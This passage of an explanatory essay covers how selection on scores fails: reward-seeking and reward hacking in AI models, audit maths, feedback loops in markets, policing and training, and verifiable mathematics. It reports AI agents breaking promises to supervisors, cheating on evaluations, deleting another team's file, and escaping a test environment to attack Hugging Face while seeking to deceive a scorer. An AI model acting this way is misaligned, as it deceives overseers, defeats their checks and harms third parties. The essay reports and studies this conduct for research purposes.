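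The researchers call the second tendency reward-seeking. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit is reward hacking, even though it may have no conception of a grader. A reward-seeker may behave well if it expects good behaviour to score highly.

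To separate the two motives, the researchers changed what a model had learned about the grader:

1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They trained the first on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader prefers one style of programming and the developers prefer another. The styles were harmless alternatives, such as two ways of writing a loop.
3. They trained the second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
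4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

If the first copy uses that style 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap in the grader's favour is 60 percentage points. Using two copies matters because reading about a style might make any model use it more often.

The researchers applied this to several stages of OpenAI's o3 training, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. Preferences between users, developers and a fictional EU regulation changed much less, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

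Another experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but the task then turned out to be impossible without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

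The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. This comparison covers only two stages of one model's training, with about 300 attempts per figure, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The method also gave sensible results on models whose habits the researchers knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat. That version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model, which Redwood had trained the same way but which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, changed much less.

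### Less cheating in the newest models

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

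| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise (the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so the exact order of the best models means little. But the gap between them and the worst is much too large to be due to chance.

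The table of broken promises suggests how these results can be reconciled with the finding that reinforcement learning makes models attend more to the grader. When the late version of o3 had learned that the grader rewards honesty, it broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early version. A model that attends closely to its grader will therefore cheat very little if it has learned that graders punish cheating. Developers who penalise cheating more consistently could lower the rate without making the model attend less to its score.

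The difference also has more ordinary causes. Højmark and colleagues tested unfinished versions of an older model, while Gray Swan tested finished products. Gray Swan's scenarios are also ordinary tasks, and earlier tests on harder ones found more cheating. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from September, notes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

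Gray Swan's results are good news for anyone who wants to use these models on similar tasks, whatever the reason for the low rates. They are weaker evidence about tasks that nobody can check, where a model that optimizes for doing the task well may behave differently from one that optimizes for the grader's score. Applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would help show which kind of model each is.

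### Hidden tests, audits and changing measures

The easiest remedy is to ask people or models not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 attempts. When the instructions didn't warn against cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved it, mostly looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test equipment. Models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating.

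The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and said that cheating meant failure, reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after a warning, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards the test equipment. Earlier audits of the same kind of task had found cheating in at most a few percent of cases, so the amount that auditors find depends on how thoroughly they look.

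Hidden tests make some kinds of cheating much harder. A program supposed to sort lists can pass ten known tests by storing the ten answers, but it more or less has to sort to pass tests its author has never seen. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason.

However, a hidden test becomes less secret each time candidates see their scores. Suppose a hidden exam has 100 true-or-false questions and candidates may resubmit as often as they like. A candidate who changes one answer at a time and watches the total can work out every answer in about 100 attempts without knowing anything about the subject. Hiding a test also can't help if it measures the wrong thing. For example, an unannounced tail count in Hanoi would still have included the tails of farmed rats.

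Audits work differently, by checking a sample of results more carefully than the usual measure does. How many to check depends on the temptation. Suppose a cheat always passes the usual check, honest work passes with probability q, and a pass earns 1 point. Auditors examine a share a of the passes, recognise every cheat among them and take away the point plus a penalty of F. Cheating then earns 1 − a(1 + F) on average, and honest work earns q, so honesty pays better if

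a > (1 − q) / (1 + F)

With a penalty of 1 point, auditing just over 10% of passes is enough to deter cheating when honest work succeeds 80% of the time. When honest work succeeds only 20% of the time, auditors must examine more than 40% of passes, or keep the lower audit rate and raise the penalty to 7 points. This is one reason to expect more cheating on hard tasks. Audits can also correct the measure, even without a penalty. Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of accepted answers and restored most of their model's accuracy.

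Real auditors miss some kinds of cheating more often than others. If Hanoi's inspectors had caught 90% of farmed rats but only 10% of rats brought in from the countryside, the ratio of imported to farmed rats among successful false claims would have grown ninefold each round. If imported rats had started at 1% of those claims, they would have reached 88% after three rounds.

Planting opportunities to cheat can reveal what auditors miss. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to programming and command-line tasks and designs them so that a computer can detect when a model uses one. This removes the need for human inspectors or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. Researchers can also test whether warning a model against some loopholes stops it from using others that the warning doesn't mention. But the count covers only the planted loopholes, and a developer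 who trained a model against them might only stop it from using those.

Changing the measure regularly helps if learning to fake it takes a long time. If a rat farm costs as much to set up as it earns in five months, nobody gains by building one for a bounty that will end in three. But officials then can't compare one year's results with the next, and the new measure may be worse than the old one, as it was when Hanoi switched to tails.

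A better verifier measures something closer to the goal. Hanoi's officials, for example, could have counted live rats on a few randomly chosen streets. The count would have been too slow and imprecise to reward individual catchers, but it might have shown the government that the bounty was failing. Because officials would have paid nobody for the result, residents would have had no reason to distort it.

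Gray Swan's score has some of this independence for now. Faisal reports that the company funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, although it also sells private tests to AI developers. If customers start choosing models by their published cheating rates, developers will have a stronger reason to train their models for that test.

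## Delayed feedback and loops that change what they measure

Selection can go wrong even if the score is accurate and complete and nobody is gaming it. The score may arrive too late, or acting on it may change what it measures.

### Corrections based on old readings

Suppose the water in a shower is 10 degrees too hot, and the bather keeps turning the tap enough to remove 80% of the error they feel. If the pipe is long, they feel the result of each turn only one or two turns later. The table shows the error in degrees.

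| Turn | Fresh reading | One turn old | Two turns old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −7.6 | −14 |
| 4 | 0 | −2.8 | −15.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0 | −1.5 | 21.5 |

When the readings are two turns old, the bather makes the same 8-degree correction three times before feeling any change. The temperature swings then grow, even though every reading was correct when the water left the tap.

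If each correction removes a fraction k of an error that is m rounds old, the rule is

next error = present error − k × error m rounds ago

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits earlier work with the exact condition for the error to die away, which is that k lies between zero and

2 cos(mπ / (2m + 1))

The largest safe correction is 2 for fresh readings, 1 for readings one round old, 0.62 for readings two rounds old and 0.15 for readings ten rounds old. For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves this limit.

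The same limits apply to gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, where k is the step size times the curvature. Smaller steps restore stability but slow the descent. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) finds that, on simple losses without noise, descent with delayed gradients is no better than waiting for each step's result before taking the next.

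Delay matters in training language models because some developers let a slightly outdated copy of the model write answers while other computers update the current version. *GAC* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning was stable with up-to-date answers but collapsed at around step 220 with a staleness setting of 8, step 150 with 16 and step 130 with 32. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that training of Llama models became unstable at a roughly constant value of staleness times learning rate, much as the formula suggests for long delays. But in its unstable runs, staleness hardly affected when the collapse came, which is hard to reconcile with the results in *GAC*. Delay may also not be the only cause of collapse, since outdated answers come from a different model than the one being trained.

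### The cobweb model

Farmers must decide how much to produce long before they know what price they will get. The cobweb model, which the American economist Mordecai Ezekiel set out in 1938, assumes that they expect the latest price to continue. When pork is expensive, they breed more pigs. The extra pork later lowers the price, so they then breed too few.

Suppose that a £1 rise in the price makes buyers want b fewer tonnes and makes farmers produce d more tonnes the following year. If the price is £1 above equilibrium this year, d extra tonnes reach the market next year, and the price has to fall to d/b pounds below equilibrium to sell them. So

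next year's gap = −(d/b) × this year's gap

Prices converge if d is smaller than b, so that supply responds less to price than demand does. On the usual graph, with price on the vertical axis, the supply curve must be steeper than the demand curve. Suppose the equilibrium price is £2 a kilo and disease pushes the actual price up to £2.50. If d/b is 0.8, the next three prices are £1.60, £2.32 and £1.74. If d/b is 1.2, they are £1.40, £2.72 and £1.14.

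This is another case of error correction. If farmers expect a price that is £1 too high, the actual price turns out d/b pounds too low, so their forecast misses by 1 + d/b. Farmers who adopt the latest price as their next forecast correct the whole miss, so k is 1 + d/b. Since k must be below 2, d/b must be below 1, which is the slope condition. Farmers who move their forecast only halfway towards the latest price halve k. When d/b is 1.2, k drops from 2.2 to 1.1 and prices settle. If those farmers had to commit a year earlier, using prices one year older, the limit on k would be 1 and prices would be unstable again.

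Real farm prices move in cycles, but the simple model describes them poorly. It predicts that high and low years alternate. Angus Deaton and Guy Laroque found in 1992 that for 13 commodities, a high price one year tended to be followed by another high price. Pig prices fit better and have often followed a cycle of about four years. But farmers can raise more pigs within about a year, so the model predicts a two-year cycle. Ronald Coase and Ronald Fowler made this objection in the 1930s, and argued that British pig farmers did not expect current prices to last.

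John Muth objected more generally in 1961 that if prices alternated as the model predicts, any farmer who noticed could make money by breeding pigs when pork was cheap, and enough such farmers would end the cycle. He proposed instead that people have rational expectations, meaning their forecasts are right on average given what they know. Price movements would then come from shocks nobody could foresee, such as disease and weather.

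We can't tell which view is right from a cycle alone. Sherwin Rosen and colleagues showed in 1994 that ranchers with rational expectations would still produce cattle cycles, because a cow sent to slaughter can't also have calves and herds take years to rebuild. Laboratory markets provide a more direct test of how people forecast. In experiments that Cars Hommes and colleagues published in 2007, participants learned enough to avoid the explosive cobweb, and average prices were close to the rational prediction. But where the simple cobweb was unstable, prices still varied more than they would have under rational expectations.

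### Forecasts that change the outcome

In the cobweb model, a forecast of a high price helps cause a low one. A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If a bank predicts that a borrower will probably default and therefore charges a high interest rate, the borrower becomes more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative if they influence the outcome they predict.

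The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data, use it, and retrain again. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it causes gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if three quantities are in the right relation:

- ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
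- γ is the least curvature of the loss.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if the influence ε is less than γ/β. If ε is larger, or the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, retraining may not converge.

A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. Suppose a website predicts how often readers will click on two types of article. Without promotion, they would click on type A 60% of the time and type B 40% of the time. The site gives more space to articles with higher forecasts, so each percentage point of forecast above 50% adds 0.3 points to the click rate, and each point below subtracts 0.3. If the forecast for type A starts at 50%, retraining moves it to 60%, 63% and 63.9%, and it settles at 64.3%, where it matches the actual click rate.

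Perdomo and colleagues' formula for this kind of example gives a best forecast of 75%, where "best" means only that it has the smallest average squared error. Readers then click 67.5% of the time, so the forecast is 7.5 points too high. Yet its error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 at the stable point, because the extra promotion makes clicks easier to predict. By the same logic, a bank could improve its predictions by charging risky borrowers so much that nearly all of them default. When predictions influence outcomes only weakly and the loss is well behaved, the stable and best models are close together.

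Some loops have no stable model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic app has roughly this problem if everyone avoids a road that it predicts will be jammed. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a random mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is. In Perdomo and colleagues' example, the forecaster could choose between 50% and 49.9% with equal probability. Each outcome would then occur half the time, and no other fixed forecast would do noticeably better on the resulting data.

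In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) argues that retraining can also work when a model's influence is strong. Suppose a video site promotes videos with long predicted watch times, so that each predicted minute adds two minutes of actual viewing. On quality alone, people would watch a good video for 3 minutes and a poor one for 1. The site starts by predicting 0 minutes for the good video and 10 for the poor one. Plain retraining raises these predictions to 3 and 21, then to 9 and 43, and the poor video stays ahead as both keep growing.

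Hardt's remedy is to penalise large predictions. With a penalty that divides each new prediction by 5, the predictions for the good and poor videos change as follows:

| Round | Good video | Poor video |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

They settle at 1 and 0.33. The numbers are far too low, but the ranking is right and the ratio matches the videos' quality.

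This result depends on the site promoting both videos equally strongly. If a predicted minute added four minutes of viewing for the poor video and none for the good one, the predictions would settle at 0.6 for the good video and 1 for the poor one. Hardt's equations allow for such differences, but retraining doesn't always recover the ranking by quality when they exist.

### What past data can't reveal

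Nobody can know how strongly a forecast will affect the outcome until someone acts on it. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) proves this for a simple model in which the outcome is the sum of a predictable part, a feedback coefficient times the forecaster's action, and noise. If nobody acted while the data were being collected, the action was always zero, so every value of the coefficient fits the data equally well, however much data there is. But each value implies a different error once people act on the forecasts.

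The model with the best record may become the worst one to use. Suppose a signal correctly indicates that a share will rise by 10%. A bold model forecasts 10% and a cautious one forecasts 2.5%. If funds trade on either forecast, they reduce the later rise by the amount forecast. The bold forecast is then wrong by 10 percentage points, because the share doesn't rise, while the cautious one is wrong by 5, because the share rises by 7.5%.

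| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 10% | 2.5% |
| Error if nobody trades on it | 0 | 7.5 points |
| Rise after funds trade on it | 0% | 7.5% |
| Error after funds trade on it | 10 points | 5 points |

Past data can still be useful despite Schmitt's theorem. If a trader is too small to move prices, the historical error is a good guide to the error in live trading. A larger trader can measure the feedback by randomly varying the size of some trades and comparing the results. Schmitt proves that this works for short-term effects that are proportional to the action. Measuring how other traders will adapt over several years is harder.

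### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Police forces sometimes use software to send patrols where it predicts crime. The predictions come from recorded crimes, but officers record many crimes only because they are there to see them. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this loop as an urn of red and black balls, which stand for the crimes recorded in districts A and B:

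1. Each day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. An officer patrols the district it stands for.
2. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

If the districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols in each settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. An officer who chose districts by coin toss would learn that the rates were equal.

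If the crime rates differ at all, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols in B approaches 100%, although a share proportional to crime would be 52%. This happens because the new records follow the replicator equation, with districts as types and crime rates as fitness.

The proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and when the rates are this close, it takes extremely long. If the districts start with equal numbers of records, B typically reaches two thirds of the patrols only once A has about a thousand times as many records as it started with. The takeover is much faster if the system discards old records, as real systems do.

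Ensign and colleagues propose a correction. The more likely the police were to patrol a district, the less often the system should keep the record of a crime they found there. Suppose districts A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, and A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The system keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves 9 from each.

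They tested this in a simulation based on two districts of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. A proportional allocation would give the first district 56.7% of the patrols. The uncorrected urn eventually gave it all of them, while the corrected urn approached the right share. Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, since they don't depend on patrols. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the first district about 60% of the patrols, slightly more than its share. These results assume that both kinds of record reflect the true crime rates. The correction can't remove other biases in the records, such as those that arise when residents of one district are less willing to call the police.

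The best real-world evidence comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles in 2011–2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared days when officers used maps drawn by an algorithm with days when they used maps drawn by human analysts. Each ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests were about twice as common in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but the algorithm's areas also had more crime.

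This is only weak evidence against a runaway loop. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car crime rather than arrests, and the researchers warn that arrest data might give worse results. The trial also switched between the two kinds of map from day to day, so it was poorly suited to detecting a bias that builds up over years. And if the analysts' maps were biased, the trial would not have detected an equal bias in the algorithm. R Street's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* reports that several researchers behind a related 2015 study, which found that the software reduced crime, had a financial stake in PredPol, the company that sold it.

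*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. PredPol was on average more accurate and fairer, but inequality between neighbourhoods grew in every PredPol scenario, and usually faster than under hot-spot policing. PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards White ones when it used records of all crimes. Bias sometimes fell for a while as crime patterns changed, so the loop was less regular than in the urn model.

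Similar loops occur wherever a decision determines which data are collected next. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give the example of speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers. Those people stop using it, so the developers collect even less of their speech. Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback can reinforce a bias, preserve it or reduce it, depending on which part of the process it affects.

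### Runaway sexual selection

Ronald Fisher described a biological loop in which a preference and the trait it favors evolve together. Suppose peacocks with slightly longer tails are healthier at first, so hens that prefer them have healthier chicks and the preference spreads. Long tails then bring an extra advantage, because more hens choose males that have them. The chicks of these pairs tend to inherit genes for both long tails and the preference, though the sons show the tail and the daughters show the preference. Selection for longer tails therefore also spreads the preference, which strengthens selection for longer tails. Unlike a costly signal, the tail can keep getting longer over generations after its length has stopped indicating health.

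Russell Lande worked out the mathematics in 1981. In a simplified version, the net advantage of a longer tail is a × preference − s × tail length, where a is how much the hens' preference matters for mating and s is how quickly a longer tail reduces survival. If G is the genetic variance of tail length and B is its genetic covariance with preference, each generation multiplies the net advantage by

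1 + aB − sG

If G is 1, B is 0.3 and s is 0.1, the process dies away when a is 0.2, because the multiplier is 0.96. When a is 0.5, the multiplier is 1.05 and the advantage of a longer tail doubles about every 14 generations. This growth can't continue for ever, because survival falls more steeply when tails are very long. The model also assumes that choosy hens survive and breed as well as other hens, and later models found that even a small disadvantage to choosy hens can stop the runaway.

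An experiment on stalk-eyed flies supports the genetic link. Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo bred males for long or short eye-stalks for 13 generations without selecting females for their preferences. Females from the short-stalk lines came to prefer males with short stalks, although females normally prefer long ones. This shows that selection on the trait can change the preference, but not that a runaway process produced the long stalks.

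John and colleagues count runaway selection as a proxy failure, in which hens use a male's tail as a proxy for fit offspring. One published commentary on their paper denies that it is a failure. Fisher's account partly supports this view. Once most hens prefer long tails, a hen that picks a healthy male with a short tail will have healthy sons that few hens want, and so may have fewer grandchildren. Preferring long tails therefore still serves a hen's reproductive success.

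The disagreement is mostly about which goal to attribute to the hen. The tail has become a bad proxy if her goal is chicks that survive well, but it may still be a good one if her goal is descendants, because the hens' shared preference has made it valuable. Either way, males may end up surviving less well than they did before the loop began.

### Training on a model's own output

As AI-written text spreads online, new training data increasingly includes the output of earlier models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models can degrade when each learns only from its predecessor's output, which they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next on its output, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

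Models trained on the output of earlier models get worse partly because rare material is lost by chance, as rare genes are in small populations. If a phrase makes up 1% of a model's output and the next model trains on 100 phrases from it, there is a 37% chance that the phrase won't be among them. The next model then can't learn it, and neither can any later one. Rare facts and styles disappear first, and small errors in each model add to those of the one before.

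Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected the same year that developers don't normally throw away their old data. When they added each model's output to the existing pool instead of replacing it, the collapse did not occur. For a simple linear model, they also proved that replacing the data makes the error grow steadily with each generation, while accumulating data keeps it below about 1.64 times the first model's error.

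Later results depend on whether collapse means that a model gets worse or only that it stops improving. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reported at a 2025 conference that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In the same year, Feiyang Kang and colleagues found that mixing one part AI-rephrased web text with two parts ordinary text could make training 5 to 10 times faster. Textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch gave worse results. Rephrased text presumably does less harm because its content still comes from people.

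Hardt (2026) works out how much real data is enough to pull a model back towards the true distribution of text. If 90% of each round's training data comes from the latest model and 10% is real, each round removes 10% of the remaining gap between the model and the real data, so about a tenth of the original gap is left after 22 rounds. The share of real data can shrink over time and the gap will still close, as long as the shares add up to infinity, as step sizes must under the first Robbins–Monro condition. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, and half of the gap never closes.

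Keeping all the old data prevents sudden collapse but slows recovery, because the pool also keeps the early models' mistakes. If 10% of each round's additions are real, the gap shrinks roughly as the number of rounds to the power −0.1, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

These formulas assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they don't account for rare phrases being lost by chance. In Hardt's model, a system that trains only on its own output never changes, while in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment it degraded severely. Developers have finite data, and they need enough real text to keep reintroducing what their models would otherwise lose.

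## Outcomes that come once, late or cannot be checked

Any selection loop needs something to survive its failures and try again. For example, a bakery's bankruptcy can improve the bread on its street only if other bakeries stay open. A loop that gets few tries, or can lose everything in one, may go badly wrong even with a perfect measure of each outcome.

### Bets that end the game

Suppose a gambler can bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Heads doubles the stake and tails loses it. If the gambler stakes everything in each round, their expected wealth is multiplied by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per round.

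| Rounds | Expected wealth | Chance of surviving | A survivor's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 60% | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.8% | 32 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.6% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 38 | 1 in 27,000 | 1,048,576 |

After 20 rounds, expected wealth has grown 38-fold, but almost every player has nothing. The average is high only because one player in 27,000 has a million times their original stake. Under Kelly's rule, a player stakes 20% of their wealth in each round. With the typical 12 wins and 8 losses, they end with about 1.5 times their starting wealth, which is far below the 38-fold average but leaves them able to keep betting.

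The survivors of the all-or-nothing bet look extremely skilled. Suppose a million people play, including ten who can predict the coin 90% of the time. After 20 rounds, about 37 ordinary players and one of the ten are left, so an investor who picks a survivor at random has about a 3% chance of finding real skill. Someone who interviewed only the survivors might conclude that staking everything is a good way to get rich, since all of them did it.

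The same odds can be harmless to a population if its members don't share the risk. Suppose each of 100 microbes has a 60% chance of dividing in two each day and a 40% chance of dying. If their fates are independent, the population grows by about 20% a day and almost certainly never dies out. But if they live in one puddle, which dries up on 40% of days and kills them all, the population has only a 1 in 27,000 chance of lasting 20 days. The expected number of microbes after 20 days is about 3,800 in both cases.

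### When experience makes people reliable

People also learn from repeated trials, and some professions get much better ones than others. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for research on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for research on how firefighters make good decisions quickly. In 2009 they published a joint paper on when to trust an expert's intuition. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* summarises their two conditions:

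- The environment is regular enough for recognisable cues to predict what will happen.
- The person has had enough practice, with timely and reliable feedback, to learn those regularities.

Kahneman and Klein thought that firefighting and medicine met these conditions fairly well. But feedback differs between medical specialties. Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of their work, with radiologists, who seldom find out which tumours they missed. Long practice may not make up for poor feedback. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* reports that hours of deliberate practice alone don't adequately explain expert performance, and calls ample, accurate feedback crucial.

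An earlier review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein discussed, found that livestock judges, chess masters and test pilots performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges performed poorly. Most of the poor performers had to predict human behaviour, which is less regular than a chess position. They also often get incomplete feedback. A judge who refuses someone bail never learns whether that person would have returned for trial.

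Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and found that the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Part of the difficulty is that political forecasters see few results. Someone who predicts the winner of every American presidential election for 40 years gets ten results. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time has a 63% chance of getting at least six right, but a coin-tosser has a 38% chance. A daily weather forecaster gets 365 results a year. Being right 60% of the time instead of 50% then gives about 36 more correct forecasts, nearly four times the typical variation from luck.

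Forecasters can sometimes get better feedback. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, Tetlock and colleagues asked volunteers about events that would mostly be settled within a year, and scored every answer. Some volunteers were accurate year after year. Scoring doesn't help much with forecasts about events decades away, because the results come too late for the forecaster to learn from them.

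The same conditions may explain why some traditions work better than others. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* contrasts farming with traditional medicine. Farmers see a harvest every year, and its causes are fairly simple. Healers treat many illnesses that go away without treatment. If 90% of patients would recover anyway, a useless remedy appears to work nine times out of ten. Later increases in yields showed that even traditional farming was far from optimal.

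Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to quick intuition, which is only part of expertise. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* finds that elite experts use intuition when they can and deliberate when they have to. Careful analysis may therefore still help in a field where intuition is unreliable.

### Proofs that a computer can check

If selection works best when the signal is accurate, feedback is fast and failures do little harm, AI should have advanced especially fast where a computer can check the answer. Mathematics is a good test of this prediction.

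To use a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by a permitted rule. It rejects a proof with even one gap, including a sound argument that skips steps, but it almost never accepts a wrong proof of the theorem as written. The main risk is that the formal theorem isn't the one people meant. For example, it may include a condition that nothing can satisfy, which makes it trivially true. People still have to read the theorem's statement, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

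A very low error rate matters most when right answers are rare. Suppose only one of a million attempted proofs is right. A human or AI judge that accepts 1% of wrong proofs would accept about 10,000 wrong proofs along with the right one. A checker that accepts no wrong proofs would leave only the right one, so developers can run huge numbers of attempts without having to sort through false successes.

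AI systems produced several major results in 2026:

- In May, according to OpenAI's *Milestone*, one of the company's models disproved a central conjecture about the 80-year-old unit distance problem. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.
- In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. It proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which amounts to a century of continuous work by one agent. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's account of where the method came from.)
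- In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that both came with versions for Lean.
- In the same month, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes, with a proof that Lean accepted. November also brought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI.

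These results fit the prediction, but they don't show that the models learned mathematics from proof checkers. The models had also learned from a great deal of mathematical writing, and a checker can be useful at the end of a project even if it wasn't used in training.

### Work that is hard to score

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared tasks that a computer can score with tasks that need human judgement. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every four months. According to Newsroom America's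 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update added much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

The results were worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". That bar was presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff.

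One model can show the same contrast. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

AI companies' own work provides further evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's models do less well on tasks from its employees than on METR's original, more checkable tasks. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Checkability can't explain the whole gap, because real tasks also tend to have vaguer instructions and depend more on knowledge of the company.

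Progress on judgement may also look slow partly because it is hard to measure. If experts disagree about which research plan is better, their ratings can fail to show a real improvement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check. It also notes that AI companies targeted those two subjects. Extra money and attention could explain some of the difference.

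### Does ease of checking set ease of training?

The AI researcher Jason Wei made a bold version of this argument in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025). He claims that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily people can check the result, and he expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

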